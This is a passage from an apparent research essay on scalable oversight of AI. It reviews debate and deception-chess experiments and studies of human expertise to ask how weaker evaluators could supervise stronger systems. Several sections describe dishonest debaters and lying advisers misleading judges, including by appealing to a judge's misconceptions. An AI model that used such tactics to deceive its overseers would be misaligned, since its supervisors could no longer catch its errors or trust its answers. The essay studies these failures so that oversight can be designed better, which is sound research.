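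Now suppose the question is whether, in the usual textbook treatment, an electric field splits hydrogen's second energy level by an amount proportional to the strength of the field. It does. The honest debater quotes the textbook's method for an energy level that several states share. The dishonest debater quotes a simpler formula from the same book, meant for a level with only one state, which gives a shift of zero. The evaluator can confirm that both quotations are genuine, but to decide which one applies, they would have to understand what it means for states to share a level and why the simple formula then fails. Someone who has never studied quantum mechanics could read the whole chapter and still not know which quotation applies.

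GPQA shows that this problem occurs in practice, since its skilled non-experts did poorly even with web access. Khan and colleagues suggest that debaters in other fields could use other kinds of evidence, such as experimental data in physics or simulations in mathematics. Such evidence might help show that a result is real, but the evaluator would still need to know what the result implies.

### Deception chess and the limits of calculation

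In chess, the rules are short and both players see the whole board, so the stronger player's advantage comes mainly from looking further ahead and recognizing more patterns. In "deception chess", a weak player takes advice from several stronger ones, some of whom are secretly trying to make the player lose. The opponent should be good enough to beat the weak player without advice, but weaker than the advisers.

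Zane (2023), a user of the forum LessWrong, organized two such games and described the first in *Deception Chess*. The player was rated very roughly 800 to 900 on the US Chess Federation's scale and had three advisers rated about 1500 to 1600, one honest and two lying. The opponent was the chess program Komodo 12, whose strength Zane put at 1200 to 1300. The player won with the advisers' help. If these estimates are right, the standard rating formula implies that the player would have scored only about 5% to 15% against Komodo without help.

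The player mostly compared the suggested moves and didn't try to work out who was lying. This was a good choice, because at the end the player was 70% confident that one of the liars was the honest adviser. That liar had planned to give good advice until the player trusted him, but the program played so badly that he never got a proper chance to use that trust. He even helped by accident when he responded to the honest adviser's queen move by inventing a danger that the queen would be trapped. Computer analysis later showed that the danger was real. A superhuman deceiver probably wouldn't make that mistake.

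The second game had a wider gap, and the player lost. The player was new to chess, and all three advisers had ratings of about 1900 on the website Chess.com. The opponent was Komodo 10, whose official rating of 1400 was probably too high. The advisers could discuss only a move or two ahead before the player lost track, so they argued from general principles instead, which made it harder for the honest adviser to show why his suggestions were better. Late in the game, he insisted that capturing a rook would be a horrible blunder. The player was short of time, followed a liar's advice, and lost the queen.

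The player had also misread chess notation and didn't know two of the advisers were lying. Forum readers disagreed about whether this spoiled the experiment. Some thought a complete beginner would lose even with honest advisers. Others replied that people overseeing advanced AI will also be confused about basic things, and that good advisers should be able to deal with that. The second view is reasonable if the goal is realism. But nobody can tell from this game whether the player lost because of poor calculation, missing concepts or the clock, and two games are far too few to show how the outcome depends on the gap.

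A related exercise, *AI debate*, presented readers with chess positions and arguments for competing moves, one of which was a mistake. In the first position, three readers with quite different ratings, including one at 2100, chose the weaker move, though the difference between the moves was small. The lowest-rated said he couldn't spot hidden traps in lines three or more moves deep. In the second position, readers could question both sides. One did so at length and became 75% confident in the deceptive adviser, whose move turned a clear advantage into a losing position. Afterwards he looked at a chess program's analysis. This gave him a correct answer from a reliable source, as the evaluator of the physics question would have, but six moves in he still couldn't see why the position was lost.

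One weakness of chess as a test of this gap is that, if the players have enough time, the advisers can play out the disputed moves on a board, much as in Irving and colleagues' Go example. Experimenters therefore also need a time limit, which means they are testing two gaps at once.

### Comparisons between kinds of gap

Khan and colleagues also tried debate without a hidden text. Debates between GPT-4 models didn't improve the accuracy of a weaker judge, Claude 2, on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects. When GPT-4 played every role, debate did worse than ordinary ways of prompting a single model on nine of ten benchmarks. Debate helped only when the judge lacked information that the debaters had.

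These tests differed in more than the kind of gap, so they don't show that debate can close only that kind. Models assigned a wrong answer to an exam question often conceded, whereas a long story usually contains something to quote for either side. A judge that knows something about the subject can also ignore the debate and rely on its own opinion. Claude 2 may also have been too weak to weigh the arguments, as the researchers suspected. These models are now several generations old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

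More recent work has recognized the problem but not solved it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls simulating the gap between people and superhuman AI "the core difficulty" in designing these studies. It reports that in a broader set of experiments, debate was again not significantly better than asking a weak model judge directly unless some information was hidden. It also warns that a weaker model may follow arguments so poorly that its verdicts are mostly noise. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) still uses hidden texts, taken from QuALITY, because a judge that sees only the debate has to decide on the strength of the arguments.

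Some researchers combine several advantages. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), stronger models debated 100 school-level mathematics problems before a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, and some of the debaters had a calculator. Most adults could check such problems with pencil and paper, so a human evaluator might not be at the same disadvantage. Carro and colleagues argue that the gap between debater and judge should ideally come from differences in several abilities, such as reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, since a superhuman system would probably be ahead in many of them. They used multiple mechanisms to create their own gap and kept the debater the same throughout, so the gap varied only with the judge.

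Combining gaps makes an experiment more realistic, but if the protocol fails, researchers have to remove one restriction at a time to find out which gap was responsible. When Khan and colleagues let a model judge read the story, its accuracy rose from 48% to 92.5%, so the missing text accounted for almost the entire gap. It would also be useful to run this check in other domains, giving some evaluators unlimited time, others the source as well, and others a short course in the subject. If they still couldn't answer the questions, they would probably lack concepts or the ability to calculate far enough, and researchers could then test whether debate helped.

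### Which gaps to expect with stronger systems

Choosing evaluators who lack the model's concepts or can't calculate as far ahead seems closest to what experts will face with systems stronger than themselves. Experts can already look things up, hire more people and take longer over important decisions, which helps with missing facts, hidden sources and lack of time. These measures help much less when a chess player can't understand a winning line even after seeing it, and adding more players of the same strength probably wouldn't change that.

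Even experiments on missing concepts only approximate the oversight of superhuman AI. A physics novice lacks ideas that thousands of people understand and that good textbooks explain in an order suited to beginners, whereas a superhuman system might use ideas that no textbook explains. The system might also be an excellent teacher, in which case oversight would depend largely on whether an expert could learn the ideas in an afternoon or would need years. We can't tell from the experiments described here which is more likely.

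Some gaps that look artificial will also matter in practice. An AI system could easily write more code in a day than its overseers could read in a month, even if they could understand every line. Hiding a story from the evaluator models that situation fairly well. It doesn't model cases where overseers could read all the code and still not see what was wrong with it.

Hidden sources and time limits also have practical advantages. The answers are known, almost anyone who reads well can serve as an evaluator, and researchers can adjust the model's advantage by changing how much of the text they reveal or how much time they allow. They can use the most capable model available as a judge, because the judge only has to be less informed, not less intelligent. These experiments are also cheap enough to repeat. Khan and colleagues spent five weeks revising their setup before the final test and collected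 6,476 human judgments in total, which would have been very hard with physicists as evaluators.

Hiding a story from evaluators is therefore a good way to test whether a protocol works at all. If evaluators can't find the truth when they understand all the evidence, they are unlikely to find it when they don't, so a failure is more informative than a success. Even a failure may rule out only one version of a protocol. Parrish and colleagues twice found no benefit from debate, but within two years other researchers had found one with similar questions. A protocol that succeeds with hidden stories still needs a test in a subject like physics, with evaluators who have the textbook.

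## How expertise is built and where it exists

A physics novice with a textbook has access to most of the facts an expert uses, but still can't tell which formula applies. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied what else experts have, mostly in chess, physics and medicine. Their work describes what evaluators in sandwiching experiments lack, and it shows that some domains have no experts good enough to supply reference answers.

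### Chess and remembered patterns

*Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) recounts how the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared the way masters and weaker players choose a move. He found that masters thought about better moves, while weaker players spent a lot of time analyzing bad ones. Masters didn't consider more moves or search noticeably deeper, though Neil Charness later found that stronger players do look somewhat further ahead, so calculation matters too. The clearest difference was in memory. After seeing a position from a real game for five seconds or less, masters could put about 23 or 24 of its 25 pieces back on the right squares. When the pieces were placed randomly, masters did no better than anyone else.

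Chase and Simon repeated the test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. On positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. On random boards, all three did worse than the beginner had done on real ones. The master did worse than de Groot's masters and complained that some positions looked "unreasonable" or came from the middle of an exchange. When Chase and Simon chose nine calmer positions, his score rose from 62% to 81%.

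Chase and Simon explained the results with "chunks", familiar groups of pieces that a player remembers as a unit. Masters, like everyone else, can hold only about five items in short-term memory, but if each item is a group of four or five pieces, five items cover most of the board. To find the chunks, Chase and Simon also had the players copy positions that stayed in plain view. Players usually put down a few pieces less than two seconds apart, then looked back at the original. The same bursts and pauses appeared when they worked from memory. According to *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), Chase and Simon estimated that a master knows 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about a decade of serious play to learn.

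If this is right, the same argument takes up more of a novice's memory than an expert's. That would explain why the advisers in the second game of deception chess could discuss only a move or two before the beginner lost track. Giving evaluators a board or written notes might help, but they would still have to work through each step separately.

Chase and Simon tested only three players, and their conclusion that stronger players have no advantage on random boards was too strong. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments that included random boards. The strongest group recalled more than the weakest in every experiment except Chase and Simon's, though most of the experiments were too small to detect the difference on their own. Players rated 400 points higher, enough to score about 91% against the weaker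 player, recalled about one more piece on a random board and five more on a real one. Chunking can explain this, because a few familiar patterns turn up on random boards by chance and masters know more patterns.

Experts outside chess also remember scrambled material from their field better than less skilled people do. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, combined 28 samples from games, music, programming and other fields. The correlation between expertise and memory for scrambled material was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for unpublished weak results.

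Gobet and Simon later extended chunking into template theory to explain how masters can remember several boards shown one after another. Chunking theory had difficulty explaining this because a new chunk takes about eight seconds to store. In template theory, a chunk that a player meets very often grows into a template. The template has a fixed core, such as the usual arrangement of pieces after a particular opening, and slots for the details that vary. Filling a slot takes a fraction of a second.

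Kim Vicente and JoAnne Wang instead proposed that experts remember more because they are sensitive to the constraints that the game's goals place on a position. Their account predicts that experts have no advantage when a position has no such constraints. In *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, Gobet and Waters tested 36 players on boards randomized in several ways and found that stronger players still remembered more, as template theory predicts.

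According to all of these accounts, expertise is narrow. Gobet and Simon cite a 1927 study in which top chess players did better than other people on memory tests involving chess but not on unrelated ones. An expert in one field can therefore serve as a novice in another, as chemists and physicists did when they tried each other's GPQA questions.

### Surface features and principles in physics

Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, asked eight physics PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to sort 24 textbook problems. Working without pencil and paper, the students were to group problems they would solve in similar ways. Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average, but the PhD students took 45 seconds per problem and the undergraduates took 30.

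Undergraduates sorted the problems by the objects in them, such as blocks on inclined planes or rotating things. The PhD students sorted them by the physical law needed for the solution, so a problem about a spring could go with one about an inclined plane if conservation of energy solved both. In a second set of problems, Chi and colleagues deliberately varied the combinations of objects and laws. One undergraduate labeled two of these problems "Conservation of Energy" because their wording mentioned energy, although both solutions depended on momentum.

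In a further task, eight novices and eight graduate students circled the words that helped them decide how hard a problem was. The two groups' choices largely overlapped, and the graduate students mostly circled a subset of the novices' words. When two other experts explained how they would approach the same problems, they mentioned features that the text didn't state, such as "no external forces" or a clear before and after, which they had inferred from ordinary phrases. Novices almost never mentioned such features.

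This is another reason verified quotations may not be enough in physics. A novice may already have noticed the right sentence and still be unable to draw the inference from it.

The sorting study has been very influential, but it's hard to replicate. Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer (2012), in *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data*, report that most attempts fail and that the failures don't get published, although their evidence is an informal survey of colleagues. They describe a larger study by Veldhuis, with 94 introductory students and 20 professors. It found the expected pattern among experts only on problem sets built to separate objects from laws, and even there the novices' behavior was more complicated. When Wolf and colleagues gave 50 problems to 18 professors and 23 novices, most of the variation came from whether people tended to make a few large piles or many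 small ones, which was unrelated to expertise.

*Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task* (Mason and Singh, 2016) tested about 400 introductory students, 21 graduate students and seven professors on how they categorized physics problems. One class, whose course didn't use calculus, was given seven of the problems from Chi and colleagues' study. In that class, 19% of students used inclined planes as a category and 31% used energy principles, whereas half of Chi and colleagues' undergraduates had used inclined planes and none had used energy principles. Students in the calculus-based course did better than those in the other introductory courses, and their performance overlapped considerably with that of the graduate students, who were well behind the professors.

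The difference between experts and novices also isn't absolute. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices* that experts relied mainly on principles but did clearly worse when problems looked alike. Novices relied mainly on appearances but could sometimes use principles.

Professors do sort problems by principle more reliably than students, so the general idea is probably right despite these criticisms, but people don't divide sharply into experts and novices. Chi and colleagues' "experts" were graduate students, and judging by Mason and Singh's results, some of them might have sorted no better than a good first-year student. A sandwiching experiment that recruits PhD students as experts and undergraduates as novices could likewise have a much smaller skill gap than those labels suggest.

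The task doesn't separate current models from experts either. Kortemeyer (2025), in *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education*, gave GPT-5 Thinking 60 questions from his old exams, and it grouped them by topic and method of solution. He ran the test only once and judged the categories himself, but the model clearly did not sort by surface features such as pulleys and ramps.

### Medical knowledge and the intermediate effect

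Better chess players remember more about a position. Medicine seemed to be an exception, because several studies found that advanced students remembered more about a patient than either beginners or experienced doctors did. Researchers call this the intermediate effect.

Schmidt and Boshuizen (1993), in *On the origin of intermediate effects in clinical case recall*, tested 120 people, 24 at each of five levels: first-year students of allied health sciences (who served as laypeople), medical students in their second, fourth and sixth years, and specialists in internal medicine. Everyone read a 270-word description of a patient with a bacterial infection of the heart. A third of each group had three and a half minutes to read it, a third had 75 seconds and a third had 30 seconds. Participants then wrote down what they remembered, made a diagnosis and explained what was happening in the patient's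 body.

Diagnoses improved steadily with experience, but memory did not. With three and a half minutes to read, all three groups of medical students remembered more than the specialists, who remembered even less than the laypeople. With only 30 seconds, the students' recall fell sharply and their advantage disappeared, while the specialists' recall changed little.

Schmidt and Boshuizen explain this as "knowledge encapsulation". Students understand a case by working through its biology in detail, which takes time and leaves them remembering many of the facts. After seeing many patients, doctors condense that detail into a few broader concepts. In this case, the phrase "septic condition" covers 26 separate statements in the text. The specialists' recall contained five times as many such summaries as the sixth-year students' recall. One fourth-year student explained the illness in 42 statements,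 while a specialist with 11 years of experience used ten.

They tested the explanation by having people talk about the disease for either 30 seconds or three and a half minutes, then read the case for 30 seconds. If detailed biological knowledge produces the students' better recall, activating more of it beforehand should restore the intermediate effect despite the short reading time, and they report that it did.

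Later studies complicate this. In *A failure to reproduce the intermediate effect in clinical case recall*, van de Wiel, Schmidt and Boshuizen (1998) repeated most of the design with four cases instead of one. Diagnoses again improved with experience, but this time recall did too, and less reading time reduced everyone's recall equally. The specialists wrote down more than those in the earlier study, and the researchers couldn't say why. They concluded that experts can represent a case either in summary or in detail.

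The task may influence how much experts recall. In *Inducing Expertise Shifts in Clinical Case Recall through the Manipulation of Processing*, Wimmers, Schmidt and colleagues (2005) gave kidney specialists and students sets of laboratory results. When the results came with a patient's history and physical examination, they found the intermediate effect, in which people with intermediate expertise recall more than either novices or experts. Experts recalled the most only when everyone had to elaborate on each item. In a similar experiment, *Case representation by medical experts, intermediates and novices for laboratory data*, Verkoeijen, Rikers and colleagues (2004) found that both experts and students remembered more laboratory results without clinical context than with it. They considered this only partly consistent with encapsulation, the theory that experts group detailed knowledge under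 broader concepts.

The intermediate effect therefore doesn't always occur. But even the studies that don't find it show that skill isn't a single quantity that simply increases. In the 1993 experiment, sixth-year students were worse than specialists at diagnosis but better at remembering the details, so which group was more skilled depends on the task.

The choice could matter a lot for oversight. Suppose a model writes a convincing account of a patient but gets one laboratory value wrong. A specialist who reads the whole account as "septic condition" might overlook the mistake, while a student working out how each value connects to the biology might catch it. But the student would be more likely than the specialist to accept a wrong diagnosis that fits all the details. This is a guess, since none of these experiments tested error detection. Experimenters can easily guard against the risk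 by having experts comment on a solution item by item, as Wimmers and colleagues did with laboratory results and as the sentence-by-sentence labels in some of the *FindTheFlaws* sets require.

Encapsulation may also make expertise less narrow than the chess studies suggest. Rikers, Schmidt and Boshuizen (2000), in *Knowledge encapsulation and the intermediate effect*, found that doctors processed cases outside their specialty in much the same way as cases within it, though this doesn't mean they diagnosed both equally well. A cardiologist is therefore a questionable choice of novice for an experiment about kidneys.

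### When experience produces expertise

Years of practice don't always produce skill. Daniel Kahneman had long documented errors of intuition and Gary Klein had long studied people whose intuition worked, so they expected to disagree when they wrote an article together. Klein's examples included fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined how it would go and acted on it. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could recognize dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how.

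Kahneman's side also had evidence, including a 1954 review by the psychologist Paul Meehl of about 20 studies comparing predictions by professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used less information. Lewis Goldberg later asked 29 clinicians to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using personality tests. For each clinician, he built a formula that imitated how that person weighed the scores. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, apparently because formulas, unlike people, always give the same answer for the same case.

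Kahneman and Klein reconciled these findings with two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough that some cues reliably indicate what will happen or what to do, and people must have the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A regular environment can still have uncertain outcomes. Good poker players lose many hands, but the best play improves their chances. Long-term political events and the future prices of individual stocks have almost no regularities to learn, however much experience someone has. Confidence isn't evidence of skill in either kind of environment.

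James Shanteau had reached a similar view earlier in *Competence in experts* (1992), where he argued that competence depends partly on the task. He noticed that researchers who thought poorly of experts had mostly studied judgments of human behavior, while those who admired them had studied stable subjects such as physics. Experts tend to do well when the thing they judge stays the same while they judge it, when similar problems recur, and when they can break a problem into parts and find out whether they were right. They do poorly when they have to predict behavior, when each case is unique, and when specialists can't agree on what they are looking at.

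Some later evidence also suggests that how well people judge depends on the task. In *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation*, which covers 43 tasks, the correlation between people's judgments and the truth was 0.42 overall, 0.22 in psychology and 0.58 in other professional areas. In *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997), differences between forecasting temperature and forecasting rain were much greater than differences between forecasters. More training can even accompany worse results. Yates, McDaniel and Brown studied finance students' forecasts of share prices partly because naive forecasters had sometimes outperformed sophisticated ones in earlier work.

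These conditions are an imperfect guide to choosing a domain. Nobody has a scale for how regular an environment must be, so it's easy to call a field regular just because its experts turned out to be good. The conditions also apply mainly to intuition, and a mathematician who can check a proof line by line depends less on feedback than a nurse who judges a baby's condition by feel. Finally, many studies of real-world expertise identify experts by asking their colleagues. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, warn against relying on reputation or style of reasoning, and require superior, reproducible performance.

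### Domains with no upper half

A domain that does not meet Kahneman and Klein's two conditions may have no one who can serve as the expert in a sandwiching experiment. The table applies the conditions to five tasks. The entries on regularity and feedback are rough judgments.

| Task | Regular patterns to learn | Feedback | How well experts do | What could supply reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
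| Choosing chess moves | Many | After every game | Far better than beginners | A chess program |
| Forecasting tomorrow's weather | Many | Within a day | Very accurately | The weather |
| Diagnosing internal diseases | Many | Often, but sometimes late | Better than students | Tests that confirm the diagnosis |
| Predicting patients' behavior | Few | Late or missing | Usually worse than simple formulas | Later records |
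| Forecasting share prices | Almost none | Prompt, but mostly luck | Sometimes worse than novices | Later prices |

In the last two rows, researchers can score predictions once the outcome is known, but they have no group of people whose judgment shows what competent supervision would look like. If an evaluator and a model together predict a patient's behavior badly, the cause may be a failure of the protocol or a lack of information that would have limited anyone. Recruiting distinguished clinicians for the upper half wouldn't settle which it was.

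A domain can still be suitable when its experts do no better than a simple formula. In the 1997 study, weather forecasters were about as accurate as a linear regression, a formula that adds up weighted measurements. Both were very accurate, so either could have filled the upper half. The domain is unsuitable when experts and formulas are both inaccurate.

Disagreement among experts causes a similar problem, and harder questions can produce it even in subjects where experts usually agree. Wolf and colleagues describe a sorting study by Lin and Singh that used quantum mechanics instead of introductory physics. Professors who graded the results sometimes preferred another person's grouping to their own, and two of them disliked calling any grouping good or poor. An experimenter who moves from first-year mechanics to research-level physics to make the task more realistic may therefore lose the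 reference answers. It's worth first giving the questions to several experts separately to check how often they agree and whether they beat a simple rule.

### Doing the work and discussing it

So far, an expert has meant someone who can do the task. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call this "contributory expertise" and distinguish it from "interactional expertise", which is the ability to discuss a field as competently as its practitioners without being able to do the work. They think interactional expertise comes from spending a long time talking with practitioners. Reading the technical literature isn't enough, partly because a reader can't tell from the papers which ones the field ignores.

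Collins and Evans test the idea with an imitation game, adapted from Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A judge who belongs to some group sends written questions to two hidden people, one who also belongs to the group and one who pretends to. In early experiments, color-blind people pretended to have normal color vision, and judges did little better than chance. Collins and Evans expected this because color-blind people grow up surrounded by talk about color. People without perfect pitch hear much less talk about what having it is like, and judges usually caught them when they pretended to have it.

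In the best-known test, Collins pretended to be a physicist who worked on gravitational waves, a field he had studied as a sociologist for decades. A specialist wrote the questions, and Collins and a real physicist answered them. Of nine researchers in the field who compared the answers, seven couldn't tell who the physicist was and two thought it was Collins.

This shows that somebody can learn to talk like a specialist without being one, but the evidence comes from one person with very unusual preparation. The result of any imitation game also depends on how probing the questions are. The philosophers Evan Selinger and Hubert Dreyfus objected that people who have never practiced a skill miss distinctions that practitioners learn through their bodies, even if a written exchange doesn't expose this. The main limitation for oversight is that Collins had to give answers that sounded right to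 specialists, while an evaluator has to notice when such an answer is wrong.

Collins and Evans think that interactional expertise is enough for some kinds of supervision. Peer reviewers often judge work they couldn't have done, and managers of large scientific projects direct specialists in many fields. Someone with interactional expertise could probably follow a technical debate, ask questions that an evasive debater hopes to avoid, and recognize objections that nobody in the field takes seriously. Finding a subtle error that neither debater mentions seems to require more. In Chi and colleagues' experiments, experts saw features of a problem that weren't written down, and it's unclear whether people can learn to do this through conversation alone.

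Researchers could easily compare fluency in a subject with the ability to do the work. They could give the same physics debates to people with a textbook, to science journalists or laboratory managers who have spent years around physicists, and to working physicists. If the journalists and managers did nearly as well as the physicists, oversight might not require the ability to do the work. If they did no better than the people with a textbook, fluency would be a poor qualification for an overseer.

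The comparison is especially relevant to systems that surpass all human experts, because no human can have contributory expertise in their work and an overseer could hope for interactional expertise at most. Collins learned about gravitational waves from a community of physicists who argued with each other and had no reason to mislead him, whereas an overseer might have to learn from the system being overseen.

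## How novices and experts make different mistakes

Novices and experts both make systematic mistakes, but often different ones, so a protocol that corrects a novice's mistakes may do little for an expert. A majority vote among many novices can correct random errors but not systematic ones, so a group of novices may not be able to replace one expert. Suppose 101 people answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if a widespread false belief lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time, and even less often with more people.

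### Misconceptions

In 1978, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton reported that many children who seemed careless at subtraction were consistently following a faulty procedure. One such "bug" is to subtract the smaller digit in each column from the larger one, whichever is on top. A child with this bug answers 144 instead of 136 for 254 − 118, but gets 258 − 114 right because it doesn't require borrowing. If half the problems on a test require borrowing, the child scores about 50%. A child who guesses half the time might get a similar score, but anyone who knows about the bug can predict which problems the child with the bug will get wrong and what the wrong answers will be.

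David Hestenes and colleagues designed the Force Concept Inventory (1992), a multiple-choice physics test, around mistakes of this kind. The wrong options are beliefs that students commonly hold. For example, many students think that when a truck hits a small car, the truck exerts a greater force on the car than the car exerts on the truck. The forces are equal, but the car's motion changes more because it is lighter. Many also think that an object needs a constant push to keep moving, which seems true in everyday life because friction slows most things down. Students may keep these beliefs even after they have learned to solve standard textbook problems.

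For an evaluator, a false belief can be worse than no belief. Michael and colleagues' judges usually started with no opinion about the answer, so they had no reason to resist a good quotation. But a physics student who thinks that motion requires a constant push may reject a true statement because it contradicts that belief, and a dishonest debater can win by appealing to the misconception.

### Illusions of understanding

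In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood how 48 items work, such as zippers and can openers. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required them to understand the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items than before. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for movie plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Researchers call this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth and have found it in experts as well as novices.

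One possible reason, discussed in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work together. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* describes a similar confusion in physics, where learners understand what they can observe and assume they also understand the underlying mechanism. AI could make this worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) argues that people tend to think they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI, and that they may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one.

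Evaluators who can't judge an answer's content may judge its style instead. This can help, because, as AISI points out, people who know little about a subject can still partly judge whether to trust an expert from the tone, confidence and crispness of a message. But language models can write confidently when they are wrong. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, long, or flattering to the user's opinions.

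### The Dunning-Kruger dispute

Novices might still be useful evaluators if they could tell when a task was too hard for them. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) argued that novices often can't. They tested Cornell University students on humor, logic and grammar. The lowest-scoring quarter were at the 12th percentile on average, but estimated that they were at the 62nd. On one logic test, these students thought they had answered 14.2 of the 20 questions correctly on average, when they had answered 9.6. Kruger and Dunning's explanation was that people need the same knowledge to do such tasks and to recognize whether they have done them well.

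Critics found two ways to explain the pattern without assuming that poor performers have any special lack of insight. The first is regression to the mean. Some people score low partly through bad luck, and if researchers use the same score to identify poor performers and to calculate how much they overestimate themselves, that bad luck looks like overconfidence. The second is that most people tend to think they are somewhat above average. If everybody makes roughly that guess, it will be far too high for people at the bottom and nearly right for people near the top. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) also explains the pattern by statistics alone.

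McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, tested these explanations with 151 students and graduates, who solved visual puzzles with two possible answers. They measured skill on 48 puzzles and had participants rate their confidence after each answer on another 90. Using separate sets removed most of the effect of luck. Poor performers were less confident than good ones, as they should have been. Their ratings were a poorer guide to which of their answers were right, but only because they had less information about the puzzles, which they used as efficiently as good performers did. The classic pattern of overestimation came almost entirely from differences in the scores.

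Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, approached the problem with a mathematical model. Let p be the probability that someone answers a question correctly, and ε the probability that they are wrong about whether they did. The probability that they think they answered correctly is then

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

If ε is 0.2, someone who gets 30% of questions right will think they got 38% right, and someone who gets 90% right will think they got 74% right. If ε is 0.5, both will think they got half right. The full model also includes people's prior beliefs about their ability, which can lead low scorers to overestimate themselves even when ε is zero. Jansen and colleagues compared a version in which everyone has the same ε with one in which low scorers have a higher ε. They repeated Kruger and Dunning's grammar and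 logic tests with about 4,000 people in each of two studies, and the results favored the version with a higher ε for low scorers.

So the popular idea that the least competent people are the most confident is probably wrong, at least for tasks like these. But both newer studies support the narrower claim that people who are worse at a task are also worse at telling which of their answers are right. The result most relevant to oversight comes from a part of Kruger and Dunning's paper in which students graded five classmates' grammar tests. The correlation between the grades they gave and the actual scores averaged 0.66 for top students and 0.37 for those in the bottom quarter. Regression to the mean can't easily explain this difference, because the students were judging other people's work. But there were only 36 graders, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

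### Fixation on a familiar solution

Experts have more solutions in memory, which can keep them from finding a different one. In a 1942 experiment, Abraham Luchins gave people a series of water-measuring puzzles, all of which they could solve by the same long method. He then gave them a puzzle that only a shorter method could solve, and 64% failed, compared with 5% of a group that hadn't practiced the long method. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set.

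To see whether it also affects experts, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *Inflexibility of Experts*, asked chess players to find the shortest win in a position, with as much time as they wanted. The players could win in five moves with a "smothered mate", a sequence that every good player knows, or in three moves with a less familiar sequence. Anyone who missed the three-move win then saw almost the same position, with one piece moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked.

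The table shows how many players found the three-move win. Weaker players saw only the second position. A separate group of 12 experts, who had seen both solutions, predicted how players would do on the first position.

| Level | With the familiar win available | Experts' prediction | With the familiar win removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| International master | 50% | 86% | 100% |
| Master | 18% | 74% | 100% |
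| Candidate master | 0% | 59% | 100% |
| Class A | not tested | none | 63% |
| Class B | not tested | none | 13% |
| Class C (average) | not tested | none | 0% |

The familiar win reduced the experts' performance to that of players about three standard deviations (600 rating points) weaker, who would almost never beat them. All the grandmasters found the shorter win, so the very best players seem to escape the effect. The groups were small, but in a second experiment with more ordinary positions, stronger players were also less likely to miss the best move.

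After finding the first solution, the players said they were looking for a shorter one. Those who failed looked for about as long as those who succeeded, so laziness doesn't explain the failures. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, tracked candidate masters' eyes and found that the players kept looking at the squares involved in the smothered mate even while they thought they were considering alternatives. The paper suggests that other experts do the same, such as doctors who overlook symptoms that don't fit their first diagnosis.

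The smothered mate was a real win, so the players' mistake was to miss something better. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* also tested positions in which the familiar move was a blunder, and all the experts and most of the novices avoided it. Experts are therefore probably most at risk when a familiar answer is good enough to pass an ordinary check. In the same way, the programmers in *FindTheFlaws* may have missed so many faults in arguments with the right conclusion partly because they stopped looking once they agreed with it.

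### Other mistakes that come with expertise

Experts can also underestimate how hard a task is for others, as they did in their predictions in the table. Once they had seen the shorter win, they found it obvious, and one said that no master would miss it. In *The Curse of Expertise* (1999), Pamela Hinds asked people with different amounts of experience to predict how long novices would take to complete a task. Those with more expertise made worse predictions because they underestimated the difficulty, and techniques meant to correct this didn't help them much. People with intermediate experience may predict novices' performance better.

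These differences matter for designing experiments as well as for judging answers. Researchers who already know where the error is may think a question is too easy and replace it with one that no novice could answer. An expert debater may also leave out a step that the evaluator needs, or overlook a misunderstanding, as in Irving and Askell's first debate.

Experts can also have trouble when the rules change. *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise* describes three experiments in which new tax rules interfered with experienced tax practitioners' reasoning and made their performance worse, while students learned the rules quickly and improved. In a study of bridge, deep changes to the rules disrupted experts more than novices. Bilalić and colleagues object that an expert at bridge isn't an expert at a modified version of the game, and the experts still outplayed the novices. Expert overseers could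 be in the same position if an AI system's new methods turn a familiar field into one where they have less relevant experience than they think.

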